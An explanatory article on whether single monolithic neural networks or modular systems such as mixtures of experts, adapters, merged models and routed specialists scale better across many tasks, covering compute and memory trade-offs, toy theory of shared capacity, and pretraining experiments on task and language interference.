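# Do Monolithic Models or Modular Ensembles Scale Better Across Many Tasks?

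## What counts as one model and what counts as many

An AI system that has to do many tasks, such as translating letters, correcting programs and solving geometry problems, can be monolithic or modular. A monolithic model is one neural network that developers train jointly on all tasks and release as a single unit. A modular system has specialised parts that people can train, use, replace or remove separately, and developers can choose among these parts or combine them. Researchers have compared the two forms since the late 1980s, and knowing which gains more from added compute, data and tasks has become more important as training has become more expensive. The choice also matters for safety, because operators can control a modular system by removing one part, which may not be possible with a single network.

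### How a language model learns

A neural network is a set of simple calculations arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer, called a neuron, multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and passes on a result. These weights make up most of the network's parameters, which NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, describes as numbers that help determine a model's output in response to its inputs. Large language models have billions of parameters and process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

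A language model's training loss measures its error in predicting the next token. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) illustrates this with "The quick brown fox". The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a good model gives "jumps" the highest. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct token, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and one in a hundred gives 4.6. Training repeatedly computes this loss over a batch of text and adjusts every parameter in the direction that lowers it.

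Developers usually train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a large and varied body of text. This gives it broad knowledge but, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes, doesn't guarantee that it will follow instructions. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller, more carefully selected set, often of requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule or a second model trained on human preferences grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to techniques applied after pretraining. At each stage, developers can keep the tasks in one model or split them among several. For example, a company can pretrain one network on broad data and then fine-tune separate copies for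 different occupations.

A specialist is a model trained for one domain, and a generalist is a model meant to serve all domains. Training on one task can improve performance on another, which is called transfer, or lower it, which is called interference or negative transfer. For example, a network that learns a hundred languages may translate a rare one better because it has also learned related languages, but a common one worse because all the languages share a limited number of parameters. Much of the dispute is about how the balance between transfer and interference shifts as models grow. Researchers often express such trends as a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, data or compute.

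### Ways of dividing the work

A dense model uses all its parameters on every input. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has layers that contain many sub-networks, called experts, and only a few of them run on each token. A component called a router chooses which experts run, and routers can also choose between whole models. An MoE therefore has two sizes, the number of active parameters it uses on each token and the total number that must be stored.

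Other designs begin with models that already exist. Ensembling runs several models and combines their outputs. Merging combines the weights of several models into one model, in the simplest case by averaging them. An adapter is a small set of added weights that specialises a base model whose own weights are frozen, or left unchanged; the best-known type is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A query router sends each request to one of several complete models, based on the request's content. In a multi-agent system, or agent team, several model instances divide a task and exchange messages.

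A system can switch between models coarsely or finely. *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (2026) compares several methods, including one in which every expert writes a whole answer and a separate scoring model picks the best, and another that scores the models' candidates token by token. It is hard to say when models that take turns within a sentence become a single model, but where we draw that line matters less than which properties of a system change when it is divided.

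### Four scales

*Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023) sorts modular designs by how they build the modules, select the active ones, combine the outputs and train the parts. These choices are independent, so a design can be modular in one respect and not in another. For the choice between one model and many, four properties matter most in practice: whether the parts train jointly or separately, whether they share weights, whether one network or several run for each request, and whether an operator can remove a part and leave the rest working.

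| Design | Training | Weights | At run time | Removing a part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | Joint | All tasks share all weights | One network, fully active | No marked parts to remove |
| MoE | Usually joint | Experts separate, other layers shared | One network, partly active | Possible, but an expert rarely matches a known task |
| Merged model | Apart, usually from a common starting model | One combined set | One network | Only by subtracting a weight change or merging again |
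| Base with adapters | Base first, adapters apart | Base shared, adapters separate | One network plus the chosen adapter | Easy; the base stays as it was |
| Query router over specialists | Apart | Separate | Several networks available, often one per request | Easy; requests need a new destination |
| Agent team | Often one model, trained once | Often identical copies | Several instances at work | Easy to drop an agent, but its abilities remain in the other copies |

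Of these designs, the MoE has the most misleading name, because its developers usually train the experts and the router together, on one mixture of data, and release them as one file. Such an MoE is a monolithic model with internal divisions, so evidence that it outperforms dense models is not evidence for separate specialists. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) notes that specialisation in most MoEs emerges from routing and optimisation rather than from design. The experts in its own chess-playing model, by contrast, are copies of one network, each trained separately in the style of a particular grandmaster. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) likewise uses an MoE to join independently trained domain experts, and adds a light router to coordinate them. Two MoEs with nearly the same architecture can therefore differ in whether their experts were trained together or separately.

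The members of an agent team are often the same generalist model with different instructions, even when they have specialist roles such as planner, programmer and reviewer. Such a team tests whether dividing the work helps, but not whether dividing the training does. Microsoft's *Toward modular models* places agent systems in the same family as methods that learn a router after the experts already exist, but that grouping fits only teams whose members are different models.

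A system can also be more modular during training than at release. On-policy distillation trains a student model to match a teacher's predictions on text the student itself writes. Developers can train several specialist teachers separately, then distill them into one student network for release. That network looks monolithic, but the classification is less clear if its training counts too.

The distinction can be stated formally at the run-time scale. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) defines a monolithic system as a single function *f*(*x*, *c*) of the input *x* and a marker *c* for which rule applies. It defines a modular system as a weighted sum, Σ *p*ₘ*y*ₘ, in which each module *m* produces an output *y*ₘ and a weight *p*ₘ. Given enough capacity, the monolithic form can compute everything the modular form can, so any advantage of modules must come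 from easier learning, lower cost or easier maintenance. In the paper's experiments on artificial data, good specialisation helped considerably when a task contained many rules but little when it contained few, and modules left to find their own specialities often failed to do so.

That failure is relevant to the last column of the table. Separately wired components do not necessarily perform separate functions. Pfeiffer and colleagues use "modularity" only for a correspondence between a system's tightly connected components and the functions they perform, which a jointly trained network may or may not have. This correspondence can be missing when a layer stores more concepts than it has neurons, so that the concepts overlap (superposition), or when a neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, so that deleting it would damage all of them (a polysemantic neuron). Conversely, a dense network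 might contain well-separated functions that no designer put there.

### What to hold equal

Whether one design beats another depends on which resources the comparison holds equal. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual estimates. Training takes about 6 × *N*ₐ × *D* arithmetic operations, where *N*ₐ is the number of active parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. Running the model takes about 2 × *N*ₐ operations per token. Memory use depends instead on the total number of parameters, plus a cache that grows with the length of the text being processed.

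In a hypothetical case, a firm can choose between a dense model with 10 billion parameters and an MoE with 36 billion total parameters, 4 billion of them active. Each parameter takes two bytes, and both models train on one trillion tokens.

| | Dense model | MoE |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 10 billion | 4 billion |
| Total parameters | 10 billion | 36 billion |
| Training operations | 6 × 10²² | 2.4 × 10²² |
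| Operations per token in use | 20 billion | 8 billion |
| Memory for the weights | 20 GB | 72 GB |

The MoE uses 40% of the dense model's compute, both in training and in use, but needs 3.6 times the memory. If the two reach the same loss, a firm with a large data centre and millions of users will choose the MoE. A hospital that wants to run the model on one 24 GB graphics card can only use the dense model. In a comparison at equal training compute, the MoE would train on 2.5 trillion tokens, which helps it if that much good text exists. At equal memory, the MoE would be compared with a dense model of 36 billion parameters, which does nine times as much arithmetic per token and may well be better.

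The firm could instead use the same 72 GB for eight separate specialists of 4.5 billion parameters each. If a router sends each request to one specialist, each token takes 9 billion operations. Running all eight as an ensemble takes 72 billion. Merging them produces a single 9 GB model that also takes 9 billion operations per token, but it is an open question how much of the eight specialists' skill survives. This arithmetic leaves out quality, but it shows that any of the three could look efficient depending on what a study counts.

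*What Broke & Why* (2026) compares a dense model of 14 billion parameters with a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model of 30 billion, about 3 billion of them active, for reinforcement learning on a machine with eight processors. The MoE does better on compute per token and maximum capacity, while the dense model does better on memory and training stability. Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, distinguish "data-centric" comparisons, which fix the number of training tokens, from "compute-centric" ones, which fix the training compute. They object that neither kind controls for total size, so they run a stricter test with total parameters, compute and data all equal. They find that an MoE can still outperform a dense model if about a fifth of its parameters are active and it trains on the same text more than once.

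The amount of training alone can reverse a result. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), very small MoEs with 10 million active parameters did worse than their dense counterparts after 200 million tokens and better after 4 billion. The amount of memory available can also reverse a result. For 10²³ training operations, the best number of experts under the formula of Ludziejewski and colleagues is one (a dense model) on a 24 GB card, eight on an 80 GB card, and 32 or more on a machine with 640 GB. Parameter counts also leave out the traffic between processors that routing causes. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* that this traffic can leave the hardware idle and slow the answers.

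Separate specialists also differ from a monolithic model in how much work it takes to add a task. Adding one to a monolithic model may mean retraining all of it and checking that performance on the old tasks has not dropped. With specialists, it means training one new specialist and perhaps a new router. This difference is a large part of the case for modular systems, but a benchmark run once on a fixed set of tasks does not measure it.

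### Where the idea came from

The original motive for using several expert networks was to reduce interference between subtasks. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) observed that a single network trained on different subtasks at different times learns slowly and generalises poorly. They proposed several small expert networks and a gating network, now called a router. Earlier systems had scored only the experts' blended output, so each expert had to compensate for the others' errors, and a change in one affected them all. Jacobs and colleagues scored each expert on its own complete answer, weighted by the gating network's choice, and the experts then tended to divide the cases among themselves.

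They tested this on four vowels spoken by 75 people, against ordinary networks with roughly the same number of parameters. Every system classified 90% of the test cases correctly. The mixtures needed about 1,100 passes through the training data to reach the required error, while the ordinary networks needed 2,200 to 2,400. The mixtures therefore trained faster but were no more accurate, though the researchers note that this data set could hardly have shown a difference in accuracy. Each mixture ended up using only two or three of its experts. Learned routers that leave most experts idle have remained a problem in the field ever since.

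Fedus, Dean and Zoph (2022) recount in *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* that each expert in these early systems was an entire network, so a mixture resembled an ensemble. Researchers later began to put the experts inside a larger network as one of its layers. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) made such layers practical at scale, with up to thousands of experts, only a handful of them active at a time, and all parts trained jointly. On a language benchmark drawn from news articles, the version with 4,096 experts reached a perplexity (a measure derived from the loss, where lower is better) 24% below that of models with similar computation per token. However, its experts also held about four billion parameters, which a comparison at equal computation does not take into account. The purpose of using experts had also shifted, from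 reducing interference between tasks to adding capacity with little extra computation.

Later work returned to independent experts for a different reason, which was to let more people help build a model and to make it easier to correct. In 2021 the computer scientist Colin Raffel called on researchers to build models the way programmers build open-source software, an argument also published in Communications of the ACM as *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software*. Raffel complained that developers release a pretrained model and then never update it. Ordinary training changes every parameter at every step, so a volunteer can't submit a small patch for a maintainer to test. Raffel proposed small updates, merging, version numbers and interchangeable modules. Microsoft's researchers hope for similar benefits, such as being able to remove an expert that learned from copyrighted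 or private data, but they say that confirming these benefits still requires substantial research. Neither Raffel nor the Microsoft researchers argue here that modular systems reach a lower loss.

Researchers have since made the comparison using several kinds of evidence, each of which holds something different fixed. Theorists work out when sharing capacity should help or hurt. Pretraining experiments add tasks or languages to a network and measure transfer and interference directly, mostly on models far smaller than commercial ones. Scaling-law fits extend these measurements to larger budgets, mostly for dense models and MoEs. Other experimenters merge, average or route between existing specialists, or run reinforcement learning on several domains together and separately. The design of released models shows what companies found worth paying for, but those choices also reflect cost and schedule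 constraints that controlled experiments leave out. Trials of agent teams usually keep the model fixed and vary the number of instances. Researchers also inspect trained networks, try to remove an ability, or have one model check another to learn whether the parts are separable enough to understand and control. A design that does well on these tests could still have poor loss.

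## What theory predicts about sharing and dividing capacity

A network with limited capacity can't hold every feature of every task. To work out which features it will keep, theorists use models small enough to solve exactly. In these models, a shared network never does worse than a divided one of the same total size, so the theoretical arguments for dividing are that a divided network uses less computation per input and needs less data, and that a shared network is hard to train well.

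### Which features a shared network keeps

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple network that must do several tasks at once. The input is a list of random numbers, and each task depends on certain patterns in that list, called features. A feature's strength, λ, measures how much of the task's answer it accounts for. A shared encoder of width *N* compresses the input to *N* numbers, and a separate decoder for each task turns those numbers into an answer. No two tasks share a feature, and each task makes up a fixed fraction π of the training examples.

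If the encoder keeps a feature, the decoder can reproduce that feature's contribution exactly. If the encoder drops it, the decoder can only guess the average, which adds λ to the task's squared error. Since a fraction π of the examples come from that task, dropping the feature adds

*u* = π × λ

to the overall loss. Huang and colleagues call *u* the feature's utility. The overall loss is the sum of the utilities of all dropped features, so the best encoder of width *N* keeps the *N* features with the highest utility.

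An encoder could also keep blends of features, but this would not lower the loss. In matrix form the loss is Tr(*M*) − Tr(*U*ᵀ*MU*), where *U* holds the encoder's weights and *M* adds up the tasks' features, weighted by frequency. By Ky Fan's theorem, the second term is largest when *U* spans the *N* leading eigenvectors of *M*. When tasks have no features in common, those eigenvectors are the *N* features with the highest utility.

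A task can therefore lose out by being rare or complex. A rare task has a small π, which lowers the utility of all its features. A complex task spreads its answer over many weak features, each with a small λ. The network learns these features only if it has room left after all the more useful ones, however long it trains. Huang and colleagues trained networks of various widths on 32 such tasks for 100,000 steps. The losses matched the formula, and training ten times longer did not lower them. When each task had only one feature, a network of width *N* learned almost exactly the *N* most frequent tasks. When the tasks also differed in complexity, utility still predicted the order, but frequency alone did not.

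### A worked example

Suppose that a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and that the features of each have strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on (1/*j*²). The common task's first five features have utilities of 0.950, 0.238, 0.106, 0.059 and 0.038, and the rare task's first two have utilities of 0.050 and 0.013. An encoder of width 4 represents the four features with the highest utility, which all belong to the common task. The rare task's first feature ranks fifth, so it is represented only at width 5 or more, and its second only at width 10 or more.

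A designer who wants to serve the rare task could divide the four slots, giving three to the common task and one to the rare task. Losing the common task's fourth feature raises the overall loss by 0.059, and adding the rare task's first feature lowers it by 0.050, for a net increase of about 0.009. The table gives results for this and some other designs, assuming that a divided system always sends each input to the right part.

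| Design | Slots stored | Slots used per input | Common task's loss | Rare task's loss | Overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, width 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.221 | 1.645 | 0.293 |
| Divided, 3 + 1 | 4 | 3 or 1 | 0.284 | 0.645 | 0.302 |
| Shared, width 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.221 | 0.645 | 0.243 |
| Divided, 4 + 4 | 8 | 4 | 0.221 | 0.221 | 0.221 |
| Shared, width 8 | 8 | 8 | 0.133 | 0.645 | 0.159 |

The overall loss weights each task by its share of the data, so it is barely affected by the shared network of width 4 learning nothing about the rare task. On a benchmark that weighted the two tasks equally, the shared network would have an average loss of 0.933 and the 3 + 1 system 0.464. The designer can get the same result without dividing the network by raising the rare task's share of the data from 5% to 6%. The rare task's first feature then has a utility of 0.060, just above the 0.0588 of the common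 task's fourth, so the shared network will learn it. Huang and colleagues also note that raising a task's frequency might teach it more efficiently than enlarging the model.

As with dense and mixture-of-experts models, which design ranks higher depends on whether they are matched on memory or compute. The shared network has a lower overall loss than the 4 + 4 system when both store eight slots, but a higher one when both use four slots per input. Both results hold generally in this model. A shared encoder can copy whatever a divided system of the same total width does, so it never does worse. A specialist of width *N* keeps the best *N* features for its task, so no shared encoder of width *N* can do better on that task.

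### Why extra width protects rare tasks

Utility determines the end result of training, but it doesn't explain how a network learns a task that makes up only one in 400 examples, as the rarest task did in some of Huang and colleagues' runs. Between two examples of that task, the network makes hundreds of updates for other tasks, which could erase what it has just learned.

Extra width helps in part because it weakens those other updates. An update is proportional to the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. Huang and colleagues prove that the combined gradient of the common tasks is at most 2√(λ₁δ), where λ₁ is the highest utility among their features and δ is the part of their signal that the encoder doesn't yet capture. As the encoder captures more, δ shrinks and the common tasks change the weights less. In the example above, four slots for the common task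 leave δ at 0.210, which caps the gradient at 0.89. Forty slots would lower the cap to 0.30.

Whether the rare feature then stays depends on the utility of the weakest common-task feature that still has a slot. Turning a slot by an angle θ from a common feature of utility μ towards a rare one of utility *r* changes the loss by (μ − *r*) sin²θ. Training therefore continues the turn if *r* is larger than μ and reverses it if *r* is smaller. At width 4, the weakest common feature has a utility of 0.059, so the rare feature, at 0.050, can't displace it. At width 5, the weakest would have a utility of 0.038, so the rare feature takes the slot.

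A network with a single neuron shows how fast forgetting can be. When the neuron leans slightly towards the rare task, each update for the common task multiplies that lean by about 1 − 2η, where η is the training step size. After *G* such updates in a row, about e^(−2*G*η) of the lean remains. With η at 0.01, that is 82% after 10 updates and 14% after 100.

To test this, Huang and colleagues withheld the rarest task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplied its examples in one concentrated batch, keeping its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks briefly learned the task after each batch but forgot it before the next, while wide networks kept part of what they had learned and built on it. The researchers later found a similar pattern in language model pretraining.

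On this account, interference shrinks as a monolithic model grows, which favours large generalists. The account also explains why a small specialist can succeed where a small generalist fails. Even the small networks could represent each task in the experiment on its own, and they failed only because more common tasks took up the capacity, which doesn't happen in a specialist.

### When tasks have features in common

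Huang and colleagues' tasks have no features in common, so they can interfere with each other but can't help each other. Suppose instead that the common task and the rare task have the same strongest feature. That feature's utility is then 0.95 + 0.05 = 1.00, and a shared encoder needs only one slot for it. At width 4, the overall loss falls from 0.293 to 0.243, because the rare task gets its main feature without using an extra slot. A divided system gains nothing from the overlap because each part must store its own copy, so it needs five slots to reach the same loss.

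Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, extends this reasoning beyond linear networks by measuring capacity in bits. Let *C* be the most information a shared representation can carry about the input. The overlap between the tasks is their total correlation, *TC*. It equals the sum of the entropies of each task's answers minus the joint entropy of all the answers. Khan proves that the information the representation gives about each task, summed over all tasks, can't exceed *C* + *TC*.

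Suppose there are ten yes-or-no tasks, and each answer is as unpredictable as a coin toss. If the answers are independent, *TC* is zero and the representation needs ten bits to determine them. If the ten answers are always the same, *TC* is nine and one bit is enough. Capacity must therefore grow in proportion to the number of unrelated tasks, or some of them will lose accuracy however good the training is.

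A designer can compromise between full sharing and full separation by grouping related tasks and giving each group its own shared part of the model. Khan expresses the gain over one shared representation as the interference that grouping removes, minus the overlap between groups that the separate parts can no longer exploit. Grouping therefore helps exactly when it removes more interference than the overlap it loses. The formula assumes that both arrangements extract the same total information about the answers. An ideal shared representation could hold the groups' separate codes side by side within the same budget, so it would do at least as well as grouping. Any gain must therefore be relative to the shared representations that training actually finds.

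Khan's experiments support this reading. They add LoRA adapters to BERT, a small language model, and fix the adapters' total rank, a measure of their capacity. In the first test, the model identifies twelve emotions in short texts, scored from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking. At a total rank of 8, one shared adapter scored 0.708, and separate adapters for groups of related emotions scored 0.821. If capacity had been the obstacle, a higher rank should have helped the shared adapter, but its score fell from 0.744 at rank 4 to 0.682 at rank 32. The shared adapter seems to have had enough capacity but to have trained badly.

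On a more varied set of eight language tasks, the differences were small. At rank 8, the shared adapter averaged 0.712, grouped adapters 0.723, and one adapter per task 0.720. Khan attributes the smaller gain from grouping to these tasks having less in common. The theory leaves out synergy, information that appears only when tasks are considered together, so it may underestimate how much some combinations of tasks gain from sharing.

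### How much data each design needs

The models so far reveal little about how many examples a network needs; Huang and colleagues drew fresh data at every training step. The strongest theoretical argument for modules applies when examples are limited. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compares how many examples monolithic and modular networks need as a task's dimension (the number of independent ways its input can vary) grows.

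Intuitively, a high-dimensional space is too large to sample. If a function has six inputs and a learner needs ten points along each, covering every combination takes a million examples. If the function is really a sum of six functions with one input each, the learner has only about 60 values to find. Boopathy and colleagues derive formulas for the expected error and conclude that a nonmodular network needs exponentially more examples as the dimension grows. The number of examples a modular network needs doesn't depend on the dimension, provided there are more examples than parameters.

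This result depends on strong assumptions. The task must be a sum of parts that each depend on only a few dimensions of the input. The network must have the same form, with modules that each receive a low-dimensional view of the input and whose outputs are added together. The analysis also treats a network as a linear function of its parameters. The exponential scaling for nonmodular networks is itself partly an assumption, because it relies on a premise from earlier work that a target function's complexity grows exponentially with dimension. The theorem therefore quantifies how much a learner gains if it has the right division, but doesn't show how to find one.

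In practice, finding it was difficult. On a task made of sums of sine waves, an ordinary nonmodular network did better than a modular one that started from random weights. Boopathy and colleagues then added a step before training that searches for a view for each module that lets the modules fit the data with small weights. With this step, the modular network needed fewer examples than either of the others, and its modules lined up with the true parts of the task. The number of examples needed still grew with the dimension, contrary to the theorem. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of training modules in high dimensions.

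Mittal and colleagues also found, on a larger scale, that modules often failed to specialise. They trained about 20,000 small models on tasks with 2 to 32 rules, giving each modular system as many modules as the task had rules. Systems that had to learn which module should handle which rule only slightly outperformed monolithic networks, because they left some modules almost unused and made others cover several rules. This problem grew worse as the number of rules rose, so learned modules did worst where a correct division would have helped most.

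These results count more against systems that must discover their own modules than against specialists that developers train separately. A developer who trains one model on mathematics and another on law has already divided the data, so the models don't have to discover a division. However, dividing tasks by subject may not separate the skills they require. Both specialists need to follow an argument and read a table, and each would have to learn these skills separately.

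### Whether scale alone can find the parts

Boopathy and colleagues' argument would be much weaker if a large monolithic network could discover the parts of a task by itself. One sign of this would be compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a network that has seen red squares and blue circles should recognise a blue square.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) argue in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* that scale can be enough for networks with no modular structure to handle new combinations of familiar modules. They built families of tasks by combining a few modules from a larger set. Choosing three of 16 modules, for example, gives 560 combinations. They trained plain networks on some of the combinations and tested them on the rest. Performance on unseen combinations improved with the number of training tasks and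 the size of the network until it was nearly perfect. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the total number of combinations.

Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a plain network doesn't need to memorise every combination. For their main family of tasks, the number of neurons needed grows in proportion to the number of modules, while the number of combinations grows exponentially with how many modules each task uses. This weakens the claim that a network must have modules built in, but it doesn't contradict Boopathy and colleagues, whose theorem concerns examples and input dimensions. The proof shows that a compact solution exists but leaves open when ordinary training is guaranteed to find it.

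Networks also failed if some module never appeared in the training data, or if two groups of modules never appeared together. They did noticeably worse when a few modules appeared only rarely, which fits Huang and colleagues' account of rare features.

*COGITAO* (2025), which introduces visual puzzles for testing networks on new combinations, checked Redhardt and colleagues' claim about size directly with networks of 1, 5 and 25 million parameters. The larger networks did no better. This is weak evidence against the claim, because all the networks trained on the same 100,000 examples, and Redhardt and colleagues expect size to help only when the data cover enough combinations.

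*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) measured how much data language models need for tasks that chain several lookups. Doubling the number of symbols in the task multiplied the data requirement by roughly four to six. The growth rate was similar for models of 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters, so the larger model still needed many more examples as the number of symbols grew.

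Much of the remaining disagreement comes from two meanings of "more data". Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) separate the number of images from the number of distinct combinations in them in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*. When they trained a network on up to four times as many images of the same combinations, its accuracy on new combinations still fell by 60 to 80%. When they added new combinations, accuracy improved, passing 90% on most of their datasets once training covered more than about three quarters of the possible pairs. In Redhardt and colleagues' experiments, more data meant more distinct tasks, so the two groups agree that variety is what matters.

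Uselis and colleagues point out that even a collection of 400 million captioned images lacks most pairings of adjectives and nouns, such as "melted apple". They also prove that a network can recognise all combinations after seeing each part in only two of them, if it represents each combination as the sum of a vector for each part. With ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 combinations out of 100. But their networks developed such representations only after seeing most of the combinations, and large pretrained vision models had them only in part.

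Built-in structure can reduce the need for variety in training, and it doesn't require fully separate networks. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) trained more than 5,000 vision models and found that accuracy usually fell as the test combinations became less similar to those in training. The most direct remedy is to give each attribute, such as colour or shape, its own sub-network, but this increases the number of parameters by 600%. The paper's design shares most of the network and adds only 16%, while improving accuracy by 23.43% over standard models. For these tasks, a mostly shared network with a small amount of separation balanced accuracy and size better than full sharing or full separation.

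### What the toy models assume

In all these models, the researcher decides how much the tasks overlap, and that choice largely determines how much sharing can save. We can't derive from a theorem how much real tasks such as translation and programming overlap. Even the frequency of a natural task is hard to measure, as Huang and colleagues note, because the same task can appear in text in many different forms. Its complexity is even harder to define.

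The toy networks also store features more simply than real ones. A linear encoder of width 4 holds only four features, whereas a real network can store more features than its width through superposition. The point at which a rare task enters may therefore be less sharp in a language model than in the worked example, and the number of slots does not convert directly into a number of parameters.

Finally, the theory assumes that routing is easier than it is in practice. Huang and colleagues' network receives a label identifying each input's task, and the divided systems in the worked example never send an input to the wrong part. A real request may have no label, or may need several skills at once, such as translating a contract and checking its arithmetic. A system of specialists then performs worse each time it routes a request incorrectly. A monolithic model doesn't have to choose between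 models, but it still has to infer the task from the request.

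## Pretraining experiments on interference and transfer between tasks

Researchers can't determine from theory how much real tasks overlap, so they measure it by pretraining many models that differ only in size or task mixture. In most of these experiments, interference shrinks as models grow but doesn't disappear. Some tasks also benefit from training alongside others, and in one experiment networks learned a task only when the data included its simpler parts.

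### Invented tasks in ordinary text

Huang and colleagues tested their account of rare tasks on OLMo, a family of language models with openly available code. They pretrained models with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, and inserted examples of two invented tasks into that text. The tasks were very unlikely to occur there by chance, so the researchers could control how often they appeared.

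Each task uses 100 random words, each standing for a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, an example is two of these words followed by a label that shows whether the first number is lower than the second. In "address analyze pony", for example, "pony" means that the first number is lower. In modular addition, the third word stands for the sum of the first two numbers, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. Each task has 10,000 possible examples. Half went into the training text and the other half served as a test, so a model that had only memorised its training examples would fail the test.

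Task frequency ranged from about 1,000 examples in every batch of training text to one example in every ten batches. The model size needed to learn a task depended on this frequency, and the larger models learned rare tasks that the smaller ones did not. On modular addition, only the larger models that saw the task often showed grokking, a delayed jump from memorising examples to solving new ones. Within a single run, models learned the more frequent tasks first.

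Timing also mattered, as in the toy networks. Long gaps between bursts of examples left the model with a higher loss, while short gaps made almost no difference. With bursts of 100 examples every 100 batches, larger models kept more of the improvement from each burst.

To find out whether a model had learned a task's structure, Huang and colleagues looked for the features that a solution needs. The comparison task requires each word's place in the hidden order. In a model that had learned this task, they found a single direction in the first layer's activations that carried this information. When they swapped the value along that direction between two examples, in 96% of cases the model's answer changed as the swapped order predicted, so the model was using the feature to answer. For modular addition, earlier work had found that networks represent the numbers as waves of different frequencies,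 so the researchers counted the waves that stood out in each model's activations. On both tasks, models acquired the features faster if they were larger or saw the task more often, and models with more of the features scored higher on the test.

The researchers measured interference on the comparison task in the first-layer neurons that mattered most for it. They computed the task's gradient over all 10,000 examples, which gives the direction that would most improve the task at that moment, and calculated its cosine similarity with the gradient from ordinary text (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). In the model with 20 million parameters, the similarity averaged 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch, which the researchers attribute to random collisions between the task and ordinary text. In the model with 1 billion parameters, it averaged less than 0.0001.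 Ordinary text was therefore changing the task's neurons in the small model but hardly affecting them in the large one.

This fits the theory's prediction that updates for common tasks do less damage in wide networks, but the gradient evidence comes from one task, three model sizes and a selected set of neurons. The invented tasks also share almost nothing with ordinary text, so the experiment could show competition between tasks but hardly any transfer.

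### The cost of adding languages

Languages share grammar, vocabulary and subject matter, so training a model on one language can improve its performance on another as well as interfere with it. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta et al., 2025) measured both effects in 774 training experiments on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters.

Their transfer score compares a model trained on one language with a model of the same size trained half on that language and half on another. Suppose the monolingual model reaches a certain loss after 42 billion tokens, the amount used for the main results. If the bilingual model needs *T* billion tokens in total to reach the same loss in that language, the score is

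score = 2 − *T*/42

A bilingual model that needs 84 billion tokens has trained on 42 billion tokens in the target language, so the second language has neither helped nor hurt, and the score is zero. The score is +0.5 if the model needs only 63 billion tokens and −0.5 if it needs 105 billion.

In models with 2 billion parameters, the languages in most pairs interfered with each other. The average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. By the formula, the bilingual model needed about 47 billion tokens of the target language in the first case and 50 billion in the second, instead of 42 billion. Close relatives such as Spanish and Portuguese helped each other, while Urdu and Pashto had negative scores with every other language considered. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Except in related pairs, help in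 one direction did not predict help in the other. Longpre and colleagues measured only some of these pairs directly and estimated the rest from fine-tuning experiments, with a method that explained 85% of the variation in the measured scores.

Larger models did better on both helpful and harmful language pairs. The benefit of transfer from Spanish to Portuguese rose modestly with model size, and the effect of harmful pairs, such as English to Chinese, moved closer to zero. Longer training had much less influence than model size on which pairs were helpful and which were harmful.

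Adding many languages to one model can raise the loss on each of them, an effect known as the curse of multilinguality. To measure it, the researchers trained models on mixtures of 4 to 50 languages in equal shares and fitted the loss on each language as

*L* = *L*∞ + *A* *K*^φ / *N*^α + *B* *K*^ψ / *D*^β

Here *K* is the number of languages, *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens in the language being tested, and *L*∞ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the loss due to limited capacity, and the third is the loss due to limited data. The fitted φ was 0.11, so doubling the number of languages raises the capacity term by about 8%. The fitted ψ was −0.04, so doubling also lowers the data term by about 3%, because what the model learns from one language helps it with others.

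To serve four times as many languages without raising the loss on any of them, a developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as many training tokens in total, which is 32% fewer tokens per language. The modular alternative is to train four models of the original size, each on a quarter of the languages. If all languages are equally hard and every request reaches the right model, the two options compare as follows, with the original model's values set to 1.

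| | One larger model | Four separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters stored | 1.4 | 4 |
| Parameters used per token | 1.4 | 1 |
| Training tokens per language | 0.69 | 1 |
| Training compute | 3.84 | 4 |

Training compute is nearly the same either way. The separate models take less compute to run but need almost three times the memory and about 46% more text in each language. The extra text matters most for languages that have little of it. The corpus holds 2.8 trillion tokens of English but only 770 million of Swahili, so a Swahili specialist would soon have to repeat its data. English has plenty of text, benefits less from other languages, and lost the most efficiency from multilingual training. These estimates are averages over a fitted curve that doesn't account for repeated text.

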